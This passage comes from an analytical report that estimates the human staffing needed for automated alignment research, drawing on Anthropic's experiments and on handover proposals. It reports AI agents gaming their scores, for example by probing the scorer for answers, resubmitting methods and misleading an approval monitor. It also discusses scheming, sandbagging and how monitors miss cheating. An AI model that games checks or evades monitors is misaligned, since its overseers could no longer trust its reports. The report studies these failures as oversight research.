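| Who answered | Output per person with AI | Share of headcount worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment managers, November 2025 | at least 1.11–1.33× | 10–25% (their answer) |
| Research staff, March 2026 | 4× | 75% |
| Staff using Claude Mythos 5 | about 6× | 83% |
| Staff using the best internal model, October 2026 | about 12× | 92% |

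Part of the increase may be real, since the models improved. The wording must also matter. People can easily call themselves 12 times as productive, but a manager who offers to do without 11 of 12 colleagues has to picture who would do their work.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has examined both kinds of claim. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that earlier research had found people poor at answering such questions accurately. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also considered the October answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

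METR's own estimate was much lower. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though they were very uncertain about that too. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

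A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be roughly right. Employees may be thinking of the tasks that AI helps with most, while the company's progress also depends on slower ones, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The twofold figure is more useful for a staffing estimate, but it measures progress in what models can do on well-specified tasks, and nobody has published an equivalent for alignment research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much".

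METR was also told that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people and only slightly from AI contributing on its own, according to the passages reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

### The quarter of the work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI use) to AL5 (full automation). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would identify a problem, decide what to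 do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic had its own models rate the work for the index, using internal records such as Slack messages. A model may rate a task as led by Claude because the records show Claude's long output but not the conversation in which two people decided what to do. If the company keeps the same method, the index is a better guide to the direction of change than to the exact share. People with access to the same data can disagree about how far automation has gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section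 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Work at AL4 still needs a supervisor, so the index doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without 26% of its researchers. Much of the time saved may come from the larger share at AL3. To convert the index into output per person, we need to know how much human time each level takes. The table treats the index as a share of working hours, with 26% at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% below that, where AI is assumed to save no time.

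| Human minutes per original hour at AL4 | Human minutes per original hour at AL3 | Output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 48 | 1.4× |
| 12 | 36 | 1.9× |
| 3 | 18 | 3.3× |

All three rows are compatible with what Anthropic published. In the middle row, cutting supervision at AL4 from 12 minutes to zero would raise the factor only from 1.9 to 2.1. Cutting human time at AL3 from 36 minutes to 24 would raise it to 2.5. For now, a staffing estimate depends more on how closely people have to direct Claude in ordinary joint work than on the share of work Claude leads.

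These figures cover all of Anthropic's AI research, which includes a lot of work with clear measures of success. The share that Claude leads in alignment research could be higher or lower. Anthropic did report safety's share of computing power separately. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research. The Business Times reports that Anthropic called these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Safety researchers may therefore hand over at least as much of their work to AI as their colleagues do, or the difference may arise because large training runs, which people still direct, use much of the computing power on the capability side.

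### Thirty thousand agents and fifty transcripts a week

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. There is no reliable public count of Anthropic's technical employees, so outsiders can't reliably calculate the number of agents per employee. METR's researchers had access to data on headcount and on which staff were responsible for progress, but the public account of their work includes neither.

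Anthropic reports that about 50 of the agents' transcripts go to people each week. They are drawn from about 100,000 that an automated system flags weekly for further automated review after the agents have acted, so about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person. A separate automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

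By the review formula, spending two hours on each of the 50 weekly transcripts would take four or five full-time reviewers (5,200 hours a year, at 1,200 hours each). Spending just ten minutes on every flagged transcript instead would take more than 700 reviewers.

The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, such as an agent attempting something it isn't allowed to do. They may not flag a transcript in which an agent follows the rules but draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment. Checking for such mistakes takes additional people who know the research, and Anthropic's figures don't show how many it has or how much of the agents' research they read.

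Anthropic nevertheless expects a small staff to do a great deal. In one scenario in its June paper, people keep control of the direction of research while AI makes them ever more efficient, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic sees itself on this path, according to The Decoder. If 100 people did the work of 10,000, a project that used to take one researcher a year, or 2,000 hours, would get 20 hours of human time. If they did the work of 100,000, it would get two hours, and people would have to use them to choose the question, direct the agents and decide whether to believe the answer.

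## Two Anthropic experiments and the human work in them

Anthropic's figures about its own staff cover every kind of AI research. In two narrower experiments, published in April and August 2026, Anthropic gave alignment problems to AI agents and described the work of both the agents and the people, which makes the experiments more useful here. In both, people picked problems with a numerical score that the agents could try to raise. In this section, the conversions into staff, hours and money are this report's own unless a source is named.

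### A small model teaches a larger one

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels, some of which are wrong. The strong model's performance can range from no better than the weak model's, if it copies the mistakes, to as good as if every label had been correct. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI system too capable for them to check fully.

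The score is the performance gap recovered:

(student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's result with correct labels − teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the student learns from the teacher's labels instead, reaching 64.6% recovers 0.23 of that 20-point gap, and reaching 79.4% recovers 0.97.

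The two scores come from the experiment, but the percentages are invented. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the five authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. They cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents weren't much cheaper than people. If the two authors worked eight hours on each of the seven days, they spent 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in the August study, their time would have cost $16,800. The agents got a far better result, but they worked seven times as many hours, started from the authors' code, and could invent new methods, whereas the authors were tuning old ones.

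The 0.97 figure also somewhat overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set more like practice material.

### Nine vague suggestions

People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these included using tools to examine a model's internals and giving some training examples more weight than others. With these starting points, the agents reached more than four times the human score. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score.

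More detailed guidance made things worse. When people prescribed a sequence of steps, the agents stopped running the quick preliminary experiments they otherwise used to test ideas. The team also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but many that sounded principled did not work. The most useful direction people gave was therefore also the quickest to write, since someone who knows the field could presumably come up with nine vague suggestions in an afternoon.

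### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

People then tried the two best methods on tasks the agents hadn't used in their search, where the student had to judge whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, where it scored about double the human result. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at the programming task. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method relying heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

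A test on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure, found an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it recovered 0.78 in the original experiment, so it wasn't the method that recovered 0.97.

The researchers suspect they were partly to blame for the failure, because they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model to evaluate each pair of answers. Someone would need to try the alternatives to find out whether the idea itself or the adaptation was at fault. That work requires people who know the production system, and it starts only after the agents have finished.

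### Cheating that nobody predicted

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and ignored the teacher. In programming, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which of those models tended to be correct.
- Some agents trained many versions that differed only by chance, kept the luckiest one, and used it to train the next generation.
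- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.
- In programming, agents wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

People had put a lot of work into preventing this. For example, they had balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess the answer from the difficulty alone. They had also collected programming solutions from several AI models so that one model's style wouldn't give the answer away, but the agents used this precaution as a shortcut. None of the authors had predicted the cheating, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat.

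Two obvious defences didn't help much. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Harder test questions from the same field didn't expose the shortcuts in mathematics and programming, because the shortcuts worked on those questions too. The team used the chat task for the main search, since it was the hardest to cheat on, and kept the mathematics and programming tasks for checking the results.

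Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, and that people will need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. That seems manageable for now, since Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have. They don't say how many hours this took, and they expect ideas may become hard to verify if agents are rewarded only for their scores.

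### Ten failures with public tests

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, ten problems instead of one (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Each problem was a well-known kind of misbehaviour in a small open model, and five agents worked on each. They read other agents' survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

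People chose three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each failure. On each benchmark, they measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, to make it harder to win by doing well on a single test. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, while one that closes 40% on all three scores 40%.

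| Failure | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best | Human ideas compared | Hours until agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) | 44 | 96% | 5 | 0 |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
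| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | none | |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 200 | 40% | none | |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | none | |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) | 221 | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents to check that the methods did more than improve scores on familiar tests. For hallucination, the agents worked on tests of whether a model's answers stick to a given document, and in the hidden benchmark the model had to judge whether summaries were consistent with their sources. For each of the ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than no training in almost every comparison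 under Petri, a tool in which one AI system converses with another to provoke misbehaviour.

A method was disqualified if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. All ten winning methods still made the model worse at following instructions. On five failures, its score fell by 9.5 to 12 points, which was within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse in performance. Before using such a method in a product, somebody would have to measure the loss more carefully and decide whether the gain in safety justified it.

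They also tried the approach on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable, spent about 60 hours creating training data for it, and Sonnet's best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet's result is more encouraging than the failed test in April, but Sonnet selected its data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

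### Monitors and mini-papers

AI did most of the checking in August. Before an agent could train anything, a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 read its code. The monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or that copied the behaviour of a stronger model, including the agent itself.

Agents also had to write a "mini-paper" about each method before they saw its results. It had to explain why the method should work, cite at least five earlier papers, and describe the training and data in enough detail for someone to repeat the work. A second monitor compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected it if they didn't match. The agent couldn't change the text afterwards, so it couldn't invent a new explanation to fit the results.

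Chen and colleagues wanted people to be able to understand the mini-papers, because the agents produced far more methods than anyone could inspect by rerunning them. The full example they publish, on a method against deception, is roughly a thousand words of dense technical prose.

After each run, another AI monitor searched the records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, for signs of cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals (some cases fell into more than one category). None of the 39 became a winning method.

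The true rate could be higher than 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. The figure also depends on a Claude model recognising misconduct by another copy of itself, and the study includes no test with planted cheating to measure how often the monitor misses it.

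### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had all worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, as long as the concept was their own. A second expert reviewed every submission.

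The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost around $130 over that time, while a researcher who used the full eight hours cost $1,200. The $4 doesn't include the cost of the processors that trained the models.

This was a harder test for the people than for the agents. The researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them, which is most of their usual work, while the agents had roughly 150 attempts at each problem. The scoring rule added to this disadvantage, because an idea that helped on most of the benchmarks but missed one could score zero, and the researcher couldn't then fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. Chen and colleagues say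 they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

They also point out that the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good the method behind it is. Suppose 150 methods all closed exactly 50% of the gap, but measurement error typically moved a score by five points. The highest score would then be about 63%.

The size of the agents' lead also depends on which numbers one compares. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six researchers closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, but the 20% is an average of all the human ideas. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human idea.

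Both ideas trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. They differed mainly in details that a researcher would normally work out by trying things.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether agents do better if they start from a researcher's idea. They started 30 new runs with one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar. For jailbreaks, they also gave a team of five agents five different human ideas. The team explored more widely at first, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 attempts, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

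This may not contradict the April experiment, where starting points from people helped a lot, because those were vague directions and the August ones were complete proposals. The August agents also had a survey of published research to read, so even the runs without a human idea started from hundreds of ideas that people had already worked out. Chen and colleagues say they weren't testing whether human ideas help. A company might reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to pay experts to write proposals for well-studied problems, but it would be wrong to conclude that it no longer needs anyone to produce new research for the agents to read.

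### The jobs left for people

Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods on a scale that people can't match, and people refine the best ones. In the two experiments, the work divided like this:

| Work | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People chose one with a single objective score | People chose ten failures that others had studied widely |
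| Suggesting directions | People wrote vague starting points | Agents chose their own after reading earlier research |
| Building the measure | People built three sets of questions and removed giveaways | People selected existing benchmarks and inspected examples |
| Catching cheating | People found it and disqualified the entries | People wrote the rules and AI monitors applied them |
| Developing the winner | People tried one method on a production model | People are meant to do this later |

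The April experiment had five authors and the August one had three, and Chen and colleagues did their work during a research fellowship at Anthropic. These counts leave out many people, because the August benchmarks came from more than two dozen published papers, each by a research team. If agents move on to failures that nobody has measured yet, Anthropic will have to build the benchmarks itself or wait for others to build them.

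Even existing benchmarks take time to check. Before accepting one, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers. They checked that the official answers were right, that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question, that the test finished in time, and that it added something to the other benchmarks. The study needed 40 to 60 benchmarks (some were parts of the same one), with three to five for each failure and one hidden one. At two minutes for each question or answer, inspecting them would take 67 to 100 hours, plus the time spent on candidates they rejected.

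The results depended heavily on this work. In one test, the agents had a single benchmark for prompt injection and closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, their method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Three more teams, each with one benchmark for jailbreaks, also found methods that didn't carry over. All of these teams raised the score they were given, so a company that had chosen the wrong test could not have told from the score.

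People also need to anticipate how a method could do well on the benchmarks and still be useless. In a longer experiment with a larger model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points, more than twice the score of the best accepted attempt, partly by making the model refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this and added a check for it. It takes experience with safety training to know that such a check is needed, and one person with that experience can prevent a mistake that would otherwise affect hundreds of attempts.

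The last job, refining the winning method, is the hardest to estimate. Chen and colleagues don't describe anyone doing it, and the attempt to use a method from April on a production model took an unknown amount of time and didn't work. The winner also may not be the right method to refine. When Chen and colleagues audited four anti-deception methods from different parts of the ranking, the winner did no better than one from the middle. People who develop only the top method may overlook others that are just as good and simpler.

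### Reading everything, or only the winners

The figure of roughly 150 methods is for each of the ten failures. The individual counts in the August report range from 44 to 221 and add up to 1,660, although its text gives a total of 1,601. By the review formula, reading the mini-papers for all 1,601 methods at half an hour each takes about 800 hours, or two-thirds of a year for a reviewer who spends 1,200 hours a year on inspection. Reading only the ten winners takes five hours.

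The assumed half hour is enough to read a mini-paper closely and look up something unfamiliar, but not to examine the code or rerun the training. The last column shows the same choices with the 12-hour inspection from the earlier examples.

| What people inspect | Number | Half an hour each | 12 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,601 | 800 hours | 19,200 hours |
| A random tenth | 160 | 80 hours | 1,920 hours |
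| The top three for each failure | 30 | 15 hours | 360 hours |
| The ten winners | 10 | 5 hours | 120 hours |

If a company ran an experiment of this size every week, it would need about 35 full-time reviewers to read everything at half an hour each, but only five to give just the winners a 12-hour inspection. The company would have a strong financial reason to choose the second option. The agents' time for all ten failures cost at most $9,600, if every agent worked the full 48 hours at $4 an hour. Reading all the mini-papers from those failures would cost $120,000 at $150 an hour.

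For these experiments, reading the winners carefully is probably better than reading a random tenth, since the losing methods affect no one unless somebody uses them. But reviewers who read only the winners would have seen none of the 39 cases of cheating and would not have learned how often the agents cheat. A random tenth would have included about four cases, though reviewers might not have noticed them from the mini-papers alone, because an agent that resubmits the same method describes it accurately each time. To find that kind of cheating, people have to read the records of what the agents did.

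### Problems without a score

Both experiments tested agents only on problems with a score. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. UK AISI expects research on such tasks to contain systematic errors that nobody detects.

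The score saves a lot of human time. Leike's suggestion that models could try many things and filter the results worked in these experiments because a computer could discard the bad ideas with almost no human effort. Without a score, somebody choosing among the 150 mini-papers on a failure would have to read them all, which would take 75 hours instead of the half hour it takes to read the winner. The choice might also be unreliable, given how often the safety researchers in the *TASTE* study disagreed.

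Some failures have no score because nobody has noticed them yet. Chen and colleagues mention failures that are new in the most capable models, or that looked too minor in weaker ones to be worth measuring. Agents that work by raising scores can't start on these until somebody recognises the problem and finds a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI could help by predicting new failures or turning a few examples of one into a test, but they haven't tried either.

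Others may be measurable but slow to show up, such as misbehaviour that appears only after an agent has worked on something for days. In the August study, five agents could make 150 attempts in two days because each attempt was short. If every attempt took three days, the same five agents would need three months, running without a break. A company that couldn't wait that long would have to test only a few ideas, and would again need people who can tell in advance which ones are worth testing.

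## Plans for full handover and the people they need first

In Anthropic's two experiments, people chose the problems and AI agents looked for solutions. Other proposals would eventually have AI systems do nearly all alignment research, including deciding what to study. These plans need most of their people before the handover, to find out whether to trust the AI systems with the job, and few researchers afterward. The staffing calculations in this section are the author's own.

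### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith aims for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he takes from Leike), which is AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This milestone is just short of handover. People might still supervise the system, and its safety might depend on them. They could read its results as they came in and step in only when something looked wrong. He uses "hand-off" only for a stage at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research.

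Carlsmith names three conditions for getting there. Developers have to be able to evaluate the research that AI produces. They also have to deal with scheming, in which an AI system pretends to cooperate while it works to gain power. They could prevent it, or find a safe way to get good research out of a system that schemes. Finally, they have to invest enough time, data, computing power and staff. Each condition calls for different people, but Carlsmith doesn't say how many.

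### Who can evaluate the research

The staff needed to evaluate research depend on how people can check it. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: "number-go-up", normal science and conceptual research. In number-go-up research, the easiest kind, the main question is whether a score improved. The questions in normal science are fuzzier, but experts in physics or biology often end up agreeing because new experiments rule out bad ideas and other people can check the mathematics. In conceptual research, no result arrives in time to settle disagreements.

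This has little to do with how abstract the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it made testable predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. He does count much work on threat models (accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe) and on safety cases (arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use).

Carlsmith is optimistic about experimental alignment research partly because AI models are easy to study. Researchers can examine and alter a model far more freely than a neuroscientist can a brain, and they can repeat experiments at computer speed. Such research has found, for example, that models trained to write insecure code also start to misbehave in other ways. Conceptual work has a poorer record. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, who complained that people had spent ten years arguing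 over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. People still couldn't tell who was right, even though both men were honest and human.

The August experiment at Anthropic supports only the easiest part of this account, since every problem in it had a score. Even for problems like these, people still have work to do once the tests exist. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper on the experiment, notes that someone has to select benchmarks again for each model, because the old ones are too easy for more capable models. The experiment also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

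One objection in the comments on Carlsmith's essay is that experiments can hide conceptual mistakes, because a team might measure something carefully and be wrong about what it means. Carlsmith replied that this is also true of biology and physics, where people have a decent record, and that companies will have commercial reasons to solve the problem in those fields. But he also says that companies might automate biology too late for alignment researchers to benefit, and that developers may not get a second chance after a mistake in a safety case, as they do after a failed training run.

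Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental research first and use it to develop better ways of checking conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can reach the MVP without major conceptual advances that no experiment could test. If he is right, a developer could manage before handover with a few conceptual researchers and a larger group of experienced experimenters. It would still need the conceptual researchers to combine many kinds of evidence into a judgement about whether the system is safe to use. They should come from more than one school of thought, so that they don't all miss the same flaw.

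### Checking the research or checking the researcher

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, such as judging a string theory textbook by reading it, from process-focused evaluation, such as judging it by who wrote and reviewed it. For an AI that does research, process-focused evaluation means studying the system itself. People might look for signs of deception in its internal workings, or train it on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check.

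The two approaches have very different staffing needs. If an AI system writes two million reports a year and people inspect a quarter of them for 12 hours each, the company needs 5,000 full-time reviewers. A team of 20 that spends three months studying each new system uses five person-years per system, however many reports the system writes. A plan for full handover almost has to rely on people who study the system rather than people who review its reports, unless AI does most of the reading.

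Scheming undermines that saving, because a system that detects that it is being studied may behave well until the study ends. The developer then has to inspect the research more strictly and rely more on that inspection. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code, where a process that catches honest bugs may miss bugs that the employee is trying to hide. A scheming system could also do worse research than it is capable of, and reviewers wouldn't see the good ideas it left out.

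This condition requires specialists in model behaviour and internals, as well as security staff who can stop a system from copying itself elsewhere or manipulating its supervisors. Carlsmith finds using a known schemer for research scary, and thinks developers should do it only temporarily, if at all. If they do, he is more hopeful about experimental work than conceptual work, because people can check experimental work more reliably.

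Some of the people a developer needs are not alignment experts. To test whether AI can help people judge work beyond their own ability, Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. In another of his tests, experts plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments for others to find. Both tests need capable participants who can't do the task unaided, and a headcount of the alignment team wouldn't include them.

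### Experts' time before the handover

Meeting the condition about resources also takes experts' time. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work for AI to learn from and few experts who can give feedback. Experts in the *TASTE* study spent about 40 minutes on each proposal. At that rate, rating 5,000 research proposals would take about 3,300 hours. The people best qualified to rate them are also the ones whose own research a company would least want to interrupt.

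Carlsmith also expects a lot of unglamorous engineering, such as building tools and interfaces for the AI researchers and fixing problems in their training. He worries that talk of leaving alignment to AI will make people complacent about how much they still have to do themselves, especially just before automation.

### Fifteen thousand researchers for each month of lead

Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2023 how much research a handover might yield. He imagined a cautious group of developers, some months ahead of its rivals, that keeps improving its AI until the next step would be too dangerous. It then stops and uses those months to have its AI systems work on alignment.

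His estimate starts with a language model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. He assumed that:

- the same chips could run enough copies of the model to produce about 20 million tokens (pieces of words) per second
- 100 tokens would advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's work
- each copy would write 50 tokens per second, and ten copies working side by side would make up one virtual researcher.

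Ten copies write 500 tokens per second, so a virtual researcher works five times as fast as a person. It works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 times as much work per day. Finnveden concluded that each month of lead would be worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. If the model were trained on 1,000 times as much computing power, in four months instead of twelve, each month of lead would be worth 1.5 million researchers working for 15 months.

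The 15,000 looks too low given his own inputs. At 50 tokens per second each, 20 million tokens per second is 400,000 copies, or 40,000 virtual researchers. He seems to have counted the longer working day in the researchers' speed but not in the total amount of work. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many tokens match a second of human research. He used 100, a figure he said he had more or less made up. If it were 1,000, the total would fall to a tenth.

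Finnveden warned that research might also slow to the pace of its human supervisors, who are few and think slowly by comparison. By his published figure, a month of lead produces 225,000 researcher-months of work. If 100 reviewers each spent 100 hours that month inspecting the work, they would have 2.7 minutes for each researcher-month. Spending an hour on each would take 2,250 reviewers. Hiring more people wouldn't solve the speed problem. When a supervisor takes a week to make a decision, the virtual researchers either wait the equivalent of 15 weeks or do 15 weeks of work that the decision may make useless.

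He also pointed out that the amount of research AI can do safely depends on how well the group has prepared, so anyone who wanted the plan to work would want to do a lot of alignment research beforehand. Some of the value of that earlier work might come from making the problem easier to automate, for example by dividing it into questions clear enough to hand over. The 15,000 virtual researchers therefore depend on human researchers who have to start years earlier and aren't counted in the calculation.

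### Customers who don't know what to ask for

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that people would know how to use such a workforce. His essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

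Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main limit on handing intellectual work to an expert. The expert might deliver something that looks right and hide its flaws. A well-meaning expert might ignore the confused parts of the request and guess wrongly what the client wanted, or each might mistakenly believe they had understood the other. He thinks people would be very ignorant clients when handing over alignment research.

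If he is right, the company needs both good reviewers and someone who knows the subject well enough to write the request. Otherwise, it may receive sound answers to the wrong questions.

A reader objected that this argument "proves way too much", because people pay others to think for them all the time, as in most office jobs. It is often easier to become confident that work is correct than to do it. This is a good objection when the buyer can reliably check the work. Another reader pictured Aristotle commissioning a quantum computer from modern physicists. Aristotle would lack the concepts to say what he wanted, and would judge their work by false beliefs about physics.

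There is little evidence on how close today's researchers are to Aristotle's position. The non-programmers in OpenAI's early experiment didn't know what to ask their AI assistant, which fits Wentworth's argument, but they were outsiders to the subject. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI output or a faulty model without telling them it is faulty, much like Leike's test with planted flaws. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find subtle ones. The proposal's author has since concluded that it mostly doesn't work in its current form, but thinks something similar might.

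The two sides disagree less if people's knowledge can grow before the handover. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay pointed out that the better people understand alignment, the more of it they can hand over. Some supporters of automation accept this. One of them, answering the charge that supporters want to avoid the hard problems, wrote that people should do alignment research now, partly or even mainly to be better placed to automate it later. On either view, a company that plans a handover should add alignment expertise first.

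### Researchers who don't add up

Finnveden's estimate counts researchers as if they were interchangeable. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, doubts that even human researchers are. He says researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, people who can lead alignment research don't stack. Each new one tends to start in a new direction. He says that adding Wentworth, for example, doesn't much speed up Yudkowsky or Christiano. Soares thought assistants and other support might make one such leader about twice as fast, but his own attempts to get several leaders to work in the same direction had failed.

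He offers a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so a hundred leaders would take as long as one. In reality some approaches take less time than others, so more people help a little, because one of them may happen to pick a faster approach.

A commenter agreed, and added that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature. Another asked whether anyone had estimated how much of alignment research has to happen in sequence. That share matters a great deal for automation, because AI researchers would be faster as well as more numerous. At Finnveden's 15-fold speed, the 30-year path takes two years. If 5% of it consists of decisions that only people can make, at human speed, it takes 3.4 years:

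(30 × 0.95) ÷ 15 + (30 × 0.05) = 1.9 + 1.5

Running a million more copies shortens neither figure.

Soares's objection is weaker for experimental work with a clear goal, where Anthropic's agents made quick progress together. But the April agents tended to settle on similar ideas, so a thousand copies of one model may explore far fewer directions than a thousand people would.

By his argument, the review formula can also overcount reviewers. If 20 experts are spread over ten approaches and the AI's most promising results all concern one of them, the formula would count all 20, though perhaps only two could judge those results well. A plan for handover needs enough experts in each approach it might rely on, and nobody knows yet which ones those are.

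### Whether organisations are ready

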